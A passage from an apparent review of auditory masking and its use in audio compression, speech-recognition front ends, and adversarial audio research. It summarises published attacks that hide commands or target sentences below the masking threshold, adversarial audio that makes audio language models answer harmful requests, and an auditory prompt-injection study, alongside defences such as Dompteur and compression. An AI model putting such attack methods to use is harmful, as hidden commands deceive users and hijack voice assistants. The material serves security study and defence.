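Backward masking is much shorter and less certain than forward masking. Painter and Spanias report that significant backward masking lasts 1 to 2 milliseconds, and cite a study in which the threshold 2 milliseconds before the masker was 25 dB lower than during the masker. Moore notes that practised listeners often show little or no backward masking, so beginners may be confusing the signal with the masker.

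### Calculating a masking threshold

Audio engineers need to predict masking for any recording, not only for pairs of laboratory sounds. The international MPEG-1 standard includes a calculation for this purpose, called psychoacoustic model 1, which Painter and Spanias describe in five steps:

1. The software computes the spectrum of a short frame (512 samples in one mode, or about 12 milliseconds) and converts it to estimated sound pressure levels.
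2. It looks for maskers. A peak that stands at least 7 dB above its surroundings counts as a tone. The software adds up the remaining energy in each critical band and treats it as one noise masker.
3. It drops maskers below the threshold in quiet. Where two maskers lie within half a Bark of each other, it keeps only the stronger.
4. It calculates how much each masker raises the threshold at its own frequency and at neighbouring ones. The function that describes the fall-off on either side is called a spreading function.
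5. It adds the power of all these individual thresholds to the power of the threshold in quiet.

The result is the masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible. For a tonal masker with level L and position z on the Bark scale, the individual threshold is

T = L − 6.025 − 0.275 z + S

S is the spreading function, and a simple version has two straight slopes. With Δz as the distance from the masker in Bark, positive towards higher frequencies,

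S = 27 Δz below the masker

S = (−27 + 0.37 × max(L − 40, 0)) × Δz above the masker

In a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers, Bernhard Seeber (2006) traced this type of model to Maiwald in 1967 and Terhardt in 1979, and called it a first approximation. Its lower slope is fixed, while its upper slope becomes shallower as the masker gets louder, which imitates the upward spread of masking.

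Shah and Raj print the same function with its signs reversed, which would make masking increase with distance from the masker. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) gives the correct signs.

The position z comes from a common approximation to Zwicker's scale, with f in hertz:

z = 13 arctan(0.00076 f) + 3.5 arctan((f / 7500)²)

Shah and Raj omit the square in the second term. The upper edges of Zwicker's critical bands show that it belongs there:

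| Frequency | Zwicker's scale | Formula with the square | Formula without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 Hz | 9 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 2,000 Hz | 13 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| 7,700 Hz | 21 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| 15,500 Hz | 24 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Now take a 1,000 Hz tone at 60 dB SPL. Its position is 8.51 Bark, so the threshold at its own frequency is

60 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.51 ≈ 51.6 dB

A frequency of 1,200 Hz lies at 9.70 Bark, 1.19 Bark above the tone. The upper slope for a 60 dB masker is −27 + 0.37 × 20 = −19.6 dB per Bark, so the masking threshold falls by 23.3 dB to about 28 dB. At 800 Hz, 1.37 Bark below the tone, it falls by 37.0 dB to 14.6 dB. Adding the power of the threshold in quiet, which is about 4 dB at 800 Hz, raises this to 15 dB but makes no noticeable difference at 1,200 Hz. Leaving out the square in the Bark formula would lower the two results by 1 to 2 dB.

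If the tone rises to 80 dB, the predicted threshold rises by 20 dB at 800 Hz but by 29 dB at 1,200 Hz, from 28 to 57 dB.

These figures are less precise than they look, because other published rules give very different answers for the same 60 dB tone. ISIP's *Tone-Masking Noise* uses a more gradual spreading curve with the same 8.4 dB offset at the masker. Painter and Spanias describe a rule with the gradual curve and a larger offset of 14.5 dB plus the masker's Bark number. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* describes a deliberately cautious rule for fast encoders, in which the threshold starts 29 dB below any masker and falls by 30 dB per Bark below the masker's frequency and 15 dB per Bark above it.

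| Rule | Threshold at 800 Hz | At 1,000 Hz | At 1,200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slopes, offset 8.4 dB | 15 dB | 52 dB | 28 dB |
| Gradual curve, offset 8.4 dB | 37 dB | 52 dB | 46 dB |
| Gradual curve, offset 23 dB | 23 dB | 37 dB | 31 dB |
| Cautious rule, offset 29 dB | 4 dB | 31 dB | 13 dB |

At 1,200 Hz, different models predict masking thresholds from 13 to 46 dB, so a sound described as "below the masking threshold" is inaudible only according to a particular model.

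### How MP3 uses the threshold

A compact disc stores each sample as a 16-bit number. MP3 and similar formats save space by storing values less precisely, which adds an error called quantisation noise. Each bit removed raises this noise by about 6 dB. The encoder splits the sound into frequency bands and uses the masking threshold to decide how much noise it can add to each band without listeners hearing it.

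In Painter and Spanias's example of a frame of pop music, some parts of the spectrum had to stay more than 20 dB above the noise, which takes about four bits per value. Other parts needed less than 3 dB, which takes one bit. Some high-frequency parts were completely masked and needed no bits. James Johnston of Bell Labs used this method to estimate that a wide variety of CD-quality recordings need only about 2.1 bits per sample to sound the same as the original.

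MP3 encoders usually use a second MPEG model instead of the one described above. Both models separate tone-like from noise-like sound, but the second does so by measuring how well each part of the spectrum can be predicted from earlier frames, since steady tones are more predictable than noise.

An encoder's quantisation noise spreads over a whole block of samples, so when a drumbeat falls late in a block, some of the noise comes before it. Backward masking hides only the last few milliseconds of this noise, and the listener may hear the rest as a faint "pre-echo". Encoders therefore switch to shorter blocks or limit how quickly the masking threshold may rise from one frame to the next.

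An encoder may also have too few bits to keep all the noise below the masking threshold. It then allows more noise where this should do the least harm, so an MP3 file at a low bit rate can contain noise that the encoder's model predicts will be audible.

### Removing masked components

An encoder stores masked sound less precisely, but a recogniser's front end could discard it. Paliwal and Lilly (1997), in *Auditory masking based acoustic front-end for robust speech recognition*, calculated a masking threshold for each frame, raised any part of the spectrum below the threshold to that level, and computed cepstral features from the result.

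Raising levels below the masking threshold to that threshold works like the floor that front ends apply before taking a logarithm, except that the threshold varies with the sound. Suppose a valley beside a strong spectral peak has a level of 10 dB in a clean recording and 25 dB in a noisy one. If the peak's masking threshold there is 28 dB, the valley becomes 28 dB in both, and the noise no longer changes the feature. If the noise raises the valley to 40 dB, the feature changes by 12 dB instead of 30.

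In noisy speech, the method improved recognition as much as raising the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 5 dB for isolated words and 3 dB for continuous speech, so the recogniser could tolerate noise roughly that much stronger at the same accuracy. Paliwal and Lilly compared the method with conventional linear-prediction features, so the result does not show how much a simpler fixed floor would have helped.

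Later systems removed masked components. *An efficient and perceptually motivated auditory neural encoding and decoding algorithm* (2019) prepares sound for spiking neural networks, which communicate by brief pulses. It discards everything below the threshold, whereas MPEG-1 only assigns fewer bits to partially masked components. Shah and Raj also set masked components to zero, then apply a cube root instead of a logarithm. They let every frequency mask its neighbours instead of searching for maskers, a simplification that can change the threshold.

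### Forward masking as a filter

Another way to change the front end, based on forward masking, is to make each feature depend on the sound just before it. *Noise-Robust Feature Extraction Based on Forward Masking* (Chiou and Chen, 2009) does this with two filters that act on each log-mel band over time.

The first imitates adaptation in the inner hair cells, which respond strongly when a sound begins and less as it continues. It is a high-pass filter with a time constant of 0.24 seconds, so it lets changes through and gradually cancels a steady level. The second imitates the way the ear accumulates sound over time:

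y[n] = x[n] + 0.3 × Σ 0.6^i · x[n−i] − 0.03 × Σ 0.98^i · x[n−i], summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here x[n] is the log-mel value of frame n. The first sum adds past values with weights that largely fade within 50 milliseconds. The second subtracts past values with smaller weights that fade much more slowly. For a constant input of 1, the output settles at 1 + 0.45 − 1.47 = −0.02, so the filter almost removes a steady sound. Chiou and Chen then added the output of each filter to the original log-mel values. This kept steady sound in the features at about its original strength and made changes at the speed of speech two or three times as large.

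They tested the filters on Aurora 3, a collection of digit strings spoken in cars in Danish, Finnish, German and Spanish. In its high-mismatch test, the recogniser is trained on recordings from a microphone close to the speaker's mouth and tested on noisier recordings from a hands-free one. The table gives the reduction in errors compared with plain mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, averaged over the four languages.

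| Filter | Well-matched | Medium mismatch | High mismatch | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 14.8% | 12.4% | 28.7% | 16.1% |
| Integration | 18.0% | 21.7% | 33.3% | 21.8% |
| Both | 19.9% | 28.0% | 38.2% | 26.2% |

In the high-mismatch test, using both filters together raised word accuracy from 42.1% to 73.9% in Finnish, but only from 76.0% to 79.5% in German. Chiou and Chen note that Finnish and Spanish, which gained most, tend to have longer words for digits, but they did not test whether this was the reason.

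The improvement was large, but it is weak evidence that imitating masking helps. Masking hides a weak sound and leaves a strong one audible, whereas these linear filters subtract part of what came before, regardless of what follows. They also reduce the influence of anything constant, including the difference between two microphones. This would help most when training and test recordings differ. Chiou and Chen compare the second filter to RASTA, a filter that removes slow changes from speech features. They did not compare their method with simply subtracting each band's average.

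### Power-normalised coefficients

Chanwoo Kim and Richard Stern developed power-normalised cepstral coefficients, which use forward masking as a threshold. After pre-emphasis, the front end measures power in gammatone bands and averages it over several neighbouring frames. It then estimates the slowly changing background in each band and subtracts it.

For the masking step, the front end keeps a running peak for each band. The peak rises when a stronger sound arrives and otherwise shrinks to 85% of its value with every frame. The front end keeps a new value if it is at least 85% of the previous peak and otherwise replaces it with 20% of that peak. After a peak of 100, for example, 90 stays at 90, but both 80 and 1 become 20. (Shah and Raj print the 20% constant as 2, which would make a masked sound twice as strong as the peak that masked it.)

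The front end then smooths the result across bands, normalises the overall power and applies an exponent of 1/15 instead of a logarithm. A final cosine transform gives the cepstral coefficients.

The masking step is stronger and lasts longer than masking in the ear. A listener can usually hear a sound that comes just after a masker even if it is tens of decibels weaker, but a drop of less than 1 dB is enough for this rule to treat the sound as masked. The rule's threshold also falls by only 0.7 dB per 10-millisecond frame, so a sound 20 dB below the peak stays masked for nearly 0.3 seconds. Forward masking in the ear has usually ended by then.

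Strong masking may still be useful in an echoing room, where weaker copies of each sound arrive after it. Kim, Chin and Stern (2014) developed a related method for reverberant speech in *Robust speech recognition using temporal masking and thresholding algorithm*. They drew on forward masking and on the precedence effect, the ear's tendency to give more weight to a sound's first arrival than to its echoes.

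Masking does not fully explain the success of power-normalised coefficients. *Feature extraction for robust speech recognition using a power-law nonlinearity* (Kim and Stern, 2009) already reported substantial improvements from an earlier version whose main new features were the power law and noise subtraction. *Power-Normalized Cepstral Coefficients (PNCC) for Robust Speech Recognition* (Kim and Stern, 2016) describes the later version, which includes temporal masking among its main features.

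### Where the predictions fail

A masking threshold describes an average listener. Moore reports that a person's threshold at a given frequency can be 20 dB above or below the average and still count as normal. People also sometimes detect sounds below their threshold, because experimenters commonly define it as the level at which a listener is right 75% of the time when guessing would give 50%.

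The model also has to assume a playback level. MPEG's model 1 sets the strongest possible tone in a file at about 90 dB SPL, but the listener controls the volume. In the worked example, a 1,200 Hz component at 26 dB lies just below the threshold of 28 dB. If the listener turns the volume down by 20 dB, the component falls to 6 dB, but the threshold falls further, to about 4 dB, because a quieter tone spreads its masking less. By this model, the component becomes audible. Small loudspeakers add errors by weakening some frequencies and distorting others. For these reasons, according to *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, practical encoders often do not exploit masking fully.

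Adding the powers of separate masking thresholds is another simplification. For two maskers that each produce a threshold of 30 dB, it gives a combined threshold of 33 dB, but in some listening experiments the combined effect was considerably larger.

The two-slope formula also fails at frequencies far from a strong masker. According to the line Allen fits to the 1924 data, a 400 Hz tone 80 dB above threshold (about 88 dB SPL) raises the threshold at 3,000 Hz by 48 dB, but the formula predicts no masking there. The data come from one listener, but the discrepancy is too large for individual differences to explain.

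Masking models predict whether someone can detect a sound, not whether they can understand speech. Listeners can use context to make up for masked consonants, as they do for frequencies missing on the telephone. A competing voice can also make speech hard to follow even when it is still audible.

### Inaudible components in a log-mel spectrogram

Whether a listener can hear a component of a sound depends on what else is sounding nearby in frequency and time. A standard log-mel front end processes each band and frame separately, so it keeps many components that a listener cannot hear. Balazs and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed filter bank, which treats every signal alike, cannot pick out exactly the parts that matter to a listener.

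Some masking occurs by accident within a band. If a 60 dB tone and a 30 dB component fall into the same mel filter, the weaker one adds only 0.1% to the energy and practically disappears. But with 80 filters, 1,000 and 1,200 Hz are three to four bands apart. Suppose the level around 1,200 Hz rises from 16 to 26 dB during a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz. The level stays below the predicted threshold of 28 dB, so a listener should not hear the change. In the front end, however, the base-10 logarithm of that band's energy rises by 1, as much as if an audible band had risen from 60 to 70 dB.

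A neural network can compare bands and frames, so it could learn to ignore changes that masking makes inaudible, but only if doing so reduces its errors on the training data. Ignoring them may sometimes not reduce errors, because a faint component that no listener can hear may still help to identify a word. Masking calculations also take time and depend on an assumed playback level.

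## Changes to recordings hidden below the masking threshold

A log-mel front end keeps masked sounds, so a sound added below a recording's masking threshold can change the recording's features while leaving it sounding almost the same. If the features change enough, the transcript changes too. Unlike an ultrasonic command, the added sound is in the same frequency range as the speech, so a low-pass filter cannot remove it.

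Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, tested how much a recogniser depends on sounds below the masking threshold. They took ordinary test recordings and removed everything that a masking model predicted to be inaudible. The word error rate of a normally trained recogniser rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. A second recogniser, trained on recordings without the inaudible parts, had an error rate of 6.10% on the reduced recordings and 6.33% on the full ones. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that normal training teaches a recogniser to use sounds that people cannot hear. However, the removal also leaves gaps in the spectrum that the first recogniser had never encountered in training, which may explain part of the difference.

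### Why amplitude measures audibility poorly

Research on adversarial examples began mainly with images, where a small limit on the change to each pixel usually keeps the change invisible. The equivalent for sound is a limit on the change to each sample, which doesn't depend on frequency or on what else is sounding. In the earlier example of a 1,000 Hz tone at 60 dB SPL, the masking threshold was about 52 dB at the tone's own frequency and 15 dB at 800 Hz. A sound added close to 1,000 Hz at 45 dB should therefore be inaudible, while one added at 800 Hz and 25 dB should be audible, although its amplitude is ten times smaller. An amplitude limit set between the two would allow the audible sound and exclude the inaudible one. The limit also stays the same during pauses in speech, when there is little to mask the change.

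Xie, Cullen and colleagues make this point in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) and instead limit the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the recording with that of the change. This is probably an improvement. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which adds masked changes to recordings to protect them against voice cloning, cites a finding that total energy follows human perception better than the other simple measures of its kind. But a single energy figure doesn't show how the energy is spread across frequencies, and *E2E-VGuard* uses it alongside a masking model.

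### Hidden sentences in Kaldi

The masking models used in music compression offered a better limit on the changes. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the MP3 masking model to attack Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model. They trained Kaldi on about 80 hours of read newspaper text, with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 words. The attack was white-box. They fed the altered files directly into the recogniser, so no loudspeaker, room or microphone could disturb the changes. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

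The best success rate was 98%, measured on 100 random pairings of a speech recording with a hidden sentence. An attempt counted as a success only if Kaldi transcribed every hidden word correctly. This result used the loosest of three masking limits, which let the changes exceed the calculated threshold by a wide margin. The lowest success rate was 91%, with music and the strictest limit.

These figures don't show how much harder the strict limit made the attack, because the researchers let the computation run for up to ten times as long as usual. In a test with a smaller, fixed amount of computation, they measured the word error rate against the hidden sentence, so a low rate meant a successful attack. For speech recordings, the rate was about 2% with no masking limit, 11% with the loose limit and 138% with the strict one.

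The method aims to keep changes below the masking threshold, but even under the strict limit, some of the sound added to speech recordings lay above it. The average excess over all times and frequencies was about 3 dB, compared with 10 dB without a limit.

The signal-to-noise ratio was misleading here too. It was 21.8 dB with an intermediate limit and 19.4 dB with the strict one, so by that measure the strict limit produced noisier recordings. But the changes exceeded the masking threshold by less with the strict limit, and listeners rated those recordings slightly higher on average, though the difference was not significant.

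Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room with headphones. In the first, 22 people typed what they heard in 21 recordings, which they could replay as often as they wished. None was a native speaker of English, and the newspaper sentences were hard, so they made errors even with unaltered speech. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. Nobody picked up the hidden sentences, and nobody recognised the added sound as speech when the researchers played it by itself.

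That test shows that the changes did not make the speech harder to understand, but people can understand speech through noise they plainly hear. The second test measured sound quality. Thirty listeners compared several versions of nine recordings with the original and rated each from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the results of 27. Versions made with a masking model scored clearly better than those made without one. Most still scored below the original, and listeners often rated the two about equally for only one recording, which was of birdsong. So people could usually hear the difference when they had the original to compare, but Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim normally would not have it.

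### Listening tests with a thousand altered recordings

A year later, Yao Qin, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported much better concealment in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser built entirely from neural networks, again with white-box access and by feeding files in directly. Lingvo uses filter-bank features, which add up the energy in frequency bands, but this did not protect it.

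The researchers altered 1,000 audiobook recordings so that Lingvo would transcribe each as a different sentence of about the original length, and all 1,000 attempts succeeded. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without any error. The rate was higher for the altered recordings because the researchers had adjusted each one until Lingvo output exactly the intended words.

For the listening tests, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones and excluded three who failed simple control questions. The tests used 100 of the recordings and included, for comparison, an older attack by Carlini and Wagner that limited only the amplitude of its changes.

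| Question | Unaltered recording | Masked changes | Amplitude limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Is this identical to the original? (answered yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Which of the two is the original? (chose correctly) | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |

The first question is closest to a real attack, because the listener hears one recording and has no reason to suspect it. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. The answers to the other two questions show that people could sometimes hear the changes. Given both versions, they picked the original two times out of three. They also got about three percentage points better at telling the versions apart during the session.

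Both research teams had to assume a playback level, and both chose a high one, with the strongest component of a recording at about 95 dB. The online listeners set their own volume, so their answers are better evidence about audibility than the calculated thresholds, although their volume and the quality of their headphones are unknown.

### Echoes in simulated rooms

Reflections in a room strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Speech remains fairly recognizable, but a hidden change may stop working because it was fitted to one network's response to one exact waveform.

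Qin and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated rooms that differed in size, echo and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. Lingvo's word error rate on ordinary speech rose to about 15% in these rooms. The masked changes and the older changes limited by amplitude both had a success rate of 0%.

The researchers then designed changes to work across many rooms. Without a masking limit, these succeeded in 63 to 65% of cases. Adding the masking limit reduced this to about 50%, and for 19% of the recordings it could not be added at all without losing the effect. The result was also no longer hidden. Listeners reported noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 6% of unaltered ones and 100% of those made without the masking limit. (The figure for unaltered recordings had been 19% in the earlier test. Qin and colleagues think that hearing some obviously noisy examples made people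 less suspicious of the clean ones.)

So the attack could be hard to hear or could survive echoes, but not both. The version that survived echoes did so only in simulation. Qin and colleagues state that it did not yet work when a real loudspeaker played it to a real microphone, and they consider success in that setting necessary to demonstrate a practical security concern.

### Transfer between recognisers

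Companies seldom publish the details of their models that a white-box attacker needs. Attackers of image classifiers often get around this by altering an image to fool a model of their own, then using the same image on the real target. The attack is said to transfer if the image fools the target too. If altered speech transferred equally well, secrecy would give a commercial assistant little protection.

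Abdullah and colleagues found that recordings altered to fool one recogniser almost never fooled another. They trained nine copies of the recogniser DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random numbers from which training starts. They then altered recordings to make one copy produce commands such as "open the door". None of 17,243 altered recordings produced the intended command in another copy, even among its ten most probable transcripts. With a second method, none of 239,968 recordings produced the intended command in another copy. The result was the same when the random starting numbers were identical, because graphics processors do not carry out calculations in exactly the same order every time, so the copies still ended up slightly different.

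None of these recordings used a masking limit. Abdullah and colleagues expected masked ones to do worse, because their makers aim for the faintest change that works, without leaving a margin. An easier test supports this reasoning. When the target was the recogniser's second choice of transcript, which is usually almost the same as the correct one, 6.5% of the faint changes transferred, compared with 40% of the strong ones.

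Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, dispute the claim that transferring altered recordings between speech recognisers is nearly impossible. They report altered recordings that transferred from DeepSpeech to other recognisers, including a commercial one from Microsoft whose design they did not know. In their view, earlier attempts failed because the recordings contained only weak traces of the intended phrase, not because of some property of speech recognisers. This does not show that hidden changes would transfer, because stronger traces of a phrase are likely to be easier to hear.

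In studies from 2026, whether an attack transfers between models also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), speech altered using a small version of Whisper caused a word error rate of 53% in a much larger version and also reduced the accuracy of recognisers of other designs. The errors were arbitrary, however, and the method rebuilt the speech instead of adding masked sound. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tried to make three open audio language models give particular answers, but recordings that worked on one model did not work on the other two. Transfer now seems realistic for an attacker who only wants a bad transcript, but it remains unreliable for producing a chosen sentence. None of these studies shows transfer for changes that people cannot hear.

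Researchers disagree about what this means for security. Abdullah and colleagues argue that white-box attacks pose little threat to commercial systems while they transfer so poorly, and that defenders should concentrate on attacks already shown to work without inside knowledge. Eisenhofer and colleagues reply that nobody should rely on secrecy, because an attacker can query a commercial system, build an approximate copy and attack that. They assume that attacks on the copy would also work on the original, which the transfer experiments put in doubt. But a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one, so it makes sense to test defences against fully informed attackers.

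### Removing what people cannot hear

If the changes are confined to sound that people cannot hear, a recogniser could discard that sound before transcribing. Shah and Raj's masking-based front end does something similar. *Dompteur*, designed as a defence by the same university group that developed the attack on Kaldi, calculates the masking threshold of each incoming recording, sets everything below it to zero, and discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers then retrained Kaldi on recordings treated the same way.

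Unlike simple filtering, this method also retrains the recogniser. Filtering alone may destroy a particular hidden change, but the recogniser still responds to the same things as before. Eisenhofer and colleagues wanted to make sure that any successful attack would be audible. They did not expect to prevent all attacks, since anyone can replace a recording with a spoken command.

The original masked attack never succeeded against the new system, which was predictable because the filter removes the sound the attack depends on. The harder test used an attacker who knew about the filter and took it into account. The attacker had to make the system transcribe each of 50 short speech recordings as "send secret financial report". The researchers also tried stricter filters, which removed sounds up to a certain margin above the calculated threshold. In the table, the signal-to-noise ratio is an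 average over short segments of the successful recordings, and a negative value means the added sound was stronger than the speech.

| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Kaldi, masked changes | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Normal Kaldi, no masking limit | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Filter at the calculated threshold | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter 6 dB above it | 46 | −4.7 dB |
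| Filter 9 dB above it | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Filter 12 dB above it | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter 14 dB above it | 0 | none succeeded |

The mild filter stopped no attacks once the attacker knew about it, but the attacker had to add more noise to the recordings. The strictest filter stopped every attempt, though Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that attacks using other recordings or sentences might have succeeded. Their main figure, an average of 24.33 dB more added noise, is weaker than it appears. It is the difference between 8.7 dB without the defence and −15.6 dB with it, and the second value is based on only two attacks, the only ones that succeeded with the 12 dB margin.

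The masking filter also made Kaldi less accurate on ordinary speech. The word error rate was 5.90% for normal Kaldi, 6.10% with the mild filter and 7.83% with the strictest. Limiting the frequency range alone lowered the error rate slightly, to 5.55%, but gave little protection. With the range cut to 300 to 5,000 Hz and no masking filter, 18 of 20 attacks still succeeded.

The filter that stopped all the attacks removes even a component 10 dB above the masking threshold, which the model predicts people will hear, so it does not strictly imitate hearing. Every informed attack defeated the version that keeps to the threshold.

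The filters are also weak against attacks on music. With the mild filter, an informed attacker succeeded with all 50 music recordings, and the added noise was about 3 dB weaker than in attacks on normal Kaldi without a masking limit. Only the stricter filters made attacks on music noisier.

To check that people would notice the changes, Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 online participants to rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong. They conclude that listeners could easily tell attacks on the defended system from clean recordings and from attacks on normal Kaldi. The very strong statistical effect they report is partly a result of the test's design, because each set of recordings also contained the untouched original and a version that the researchers deliberately made worse than all the others.

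### Other defences and informed attackers

Eisenhofer and colleagues complain that most earlier defences were tested only against attackers who did not know about them. One such defence transcribes a recording as a whole and again in pieces, assuming that the two transcripts will agree for real speech but not for altered speech. It detected existing attacks well, and its inventors also tried some attacks designed to defeat it, but later work showed that those tests were too weak.

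Another defence runs several different recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts disagree too much. It relies on the poor transfer of attacks between recognisers, so it would not detect recordings that fool all of them in the same way. It also needs several times as much computation as running one recogniser.

Lossy compression is easier to apply. MP3 encoding tends to remove changes hidden below the masking threshold because it is least precise where sound is masked. Schönherr and colleagues tried this briefly on their own altered recordings. After MP3 encoding, Kaldi no longer transcribed the hidden sentences correctly, but it did not recover the original ones either, perhaps because it had never been trained on compressed speech. They predicted that a system trained on such speech would still be vulnerable, but to changes in the audible range. *Dompteur* later found much the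 same with its own filter.

Later studies reported more success using compression against these attacks. Roh and colleagues describe one in which MP3 encoding removed the effect of altered recordings. They also describe a detector that checks whether the transcript changes after such processing, and cite work from 2025 in which an attack on audio language models failed almost completely after a neural network compressed the recording.

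Their own experiments show how much the effect of compression depends on the attacker. They prepared recordings to survive compression and tested them on three open audio language models to which they had white-box access. After compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls, an average of 85.5% still produced the attacker's intended answer at moderate bit rates. A more conventional attack with the same preparation never exceeded 26%. AAC compression reduced success on spoken banking requests to 2% or less for two of the models, but only to between 54% and 66% for the third.

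As Roh and colleagues say, compression is therefore not a reliable defence against a well-informed attacker. It may still force such an attacker to add sound that listeners can hear. In one of their tests, the added sound had about a quarter of the energy of the speech. They report that the speech remained easy to understand, but speech can be easy to understand even when it sounds clearly altered.

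Attacks that aren't designed to withstand later processing of the recording have mixed results. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) altered recordings so that audio language models would answer harmful requests, then processed the altered recordings. After AAC compression, 15 of 23 attacks still worked on one version of Qwen2.5-Omni and 16 of 23 on a larger one. Fewer worked on either version after MP3 compression. Halving the usual sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz, left between 3 and 10 attacks working on each of the three models tested.

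### From inaudible to unremarkable changes

Large recognisers and audio language models remain vulnerable to small changes, but recent attacks on them rely less on masking. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) leaves masking out of its experiments on the grounds that simple filtering easily removes changes hidden this way. It found that changes resembling the natural echo of a room distorted the sound less than added noise did. A listener may hear the echo without finding it suspicious. Because the change is meant to be heard, a filter that removes inaudible components offers no obvious protection.

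Xie and colleagues attacked wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that makes errors in only about 2% of words on clean audiobooks. Adding sound 20 dB below the speech raised the error rate to 35.6%, and their system could compute this sound quickly enough to interfere with someone who was still talking. The attack caused arbitrary errors rather than making the recogniser output a sentence the attacker had chosen. Speech does not always mask a sound 20 dB below it, so listeners may still hear the added sound.

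Researchers still use masking models to attack speech enhancement software, which cleans up noisy speech and often runs before a recogniser. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses a masking threshold to limit the changes made to a recording, and varies how far they may exceed it.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested similar software with unusually demanding listeners, 15 audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment. Given 12 pairs of clean and altered recordings, the listeners told the two versions apart slightly more often than chance, but not by a statistically significant margin. Yet after the software processed the altered recordings, the speech was unintelligible. The paper calls its evidence that the changes are inaudible preliminary, because the listeners' results might have been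 significant under a less cautious statistical test.

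## Speech that machines transcribe and listeners cannot understand

Unlike masked changes, which listeners do not notice, the hidden voice commands that researchers demonstrated between 2015 and 2019 are plainly audible. People hear noise or a garbled voice, but the recogniser transcribes a command such as "turn on airplane mode". These commands remove or scramble information that listeners use but the recogniser's front end discards. This makes the speech harder for a person to understand but barely changes what the network receives.

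### Different waveforms with the same features

Feature extraction turns many different waveforms into the same features. The simplest example is a shift in phase. Four samples of a tone might be 1, 0, −1, 0. The same tone a quarter of a cycle later gives 0, 1, 0, −1, so every sample is different. At the tone's frequency, the discrete Fourier transform gives 2 for the first set and −2j for the second. The front end keeps only the magnitude, which is 2 for both.

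Nobody could hear this difference in a single steady tone, but when a sound has several components, shifting one of them changes the shape of the whole wave. Suppose two tones, each with an amplitude of 1, reach their peaks together, and one has twice the frequency of the other. Their sum swings between 2 and −1.125. If the higher tone shifts by a quarter of its own cycle, the sum swings between 1.76 and −1.76, although both tones are as strong as before. People can hear some of these changes, especially when the components lie within one critical band.

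The Fourier transform is reversible, although Abdullah and colleagues call it many-to-one in their 2019 study of hidden commands. Information is lost when the front end drops the phase. Even then, overlapping frames limit which waveforms could have produced the remaining spectra, because each moment of sound affects more than one spectrum. Summing the energy in mel bands loses more detail, and keeping only the first few cepstral coefficients loses still more.

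### Hidden commands in 2015 and 2016

*Cocaine Noodles* (2015), by Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, tested five commands on one Android phone. The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often misrecognised as "OK Google". The sounds used for the commands kept enough acoustic information for the recogniser but lost much of what a listener would use. The phone carried out all the selected commands from 30 centimetres away in a fairly quiet room.

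Online workers then typed what they heard. To score each answer, the researchers counted the phonemes, or basic speech sounds, they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, and divided by the number in the command. More than 95% of answers for the ordinary "OK Google" were perfect. For the hidden version the median score was 1, so a typical answer needed as many corrections as the phrase has phonemes. (The paper equates this with two phonemes, but "OK Google" has eight.) Answers included "cookie crew crow" and "ok cocoa", though one worker came close with "Open Google".

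The difference between ordinary and hidden versions was smaller for the other commands, perhaps because longer phrases give listeners more context. Vaidya and colleagues had also favoured sounds that earlier listeners found difficult, so their results show that some hidden commands are hard to understand, but not how hard a typical one is.

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the black-box attack with two phones, an improved Google recogniser and background noise. They played each version of a command 40 times. Online workers could replay the recordings and earned a bonus for correct answers. Four of the researchers judged whether each answer meant the same as the command.

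| Command | Ordinary version: phones | Ordinary version: people | Hidden version: phones | Hidden version: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 89% | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 69% | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 87% | 40% | 94% |

The attack worked for "OK Google", but people understood the hidden version of "Call 911" far more often than the phones did, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. People understood 41% of the hidden commands overall, but the rate varied greatly between commands. The phones also failed to identify speech from more than 3.5 metres away, or when the signal-to-noise ratio was below 5 dB.

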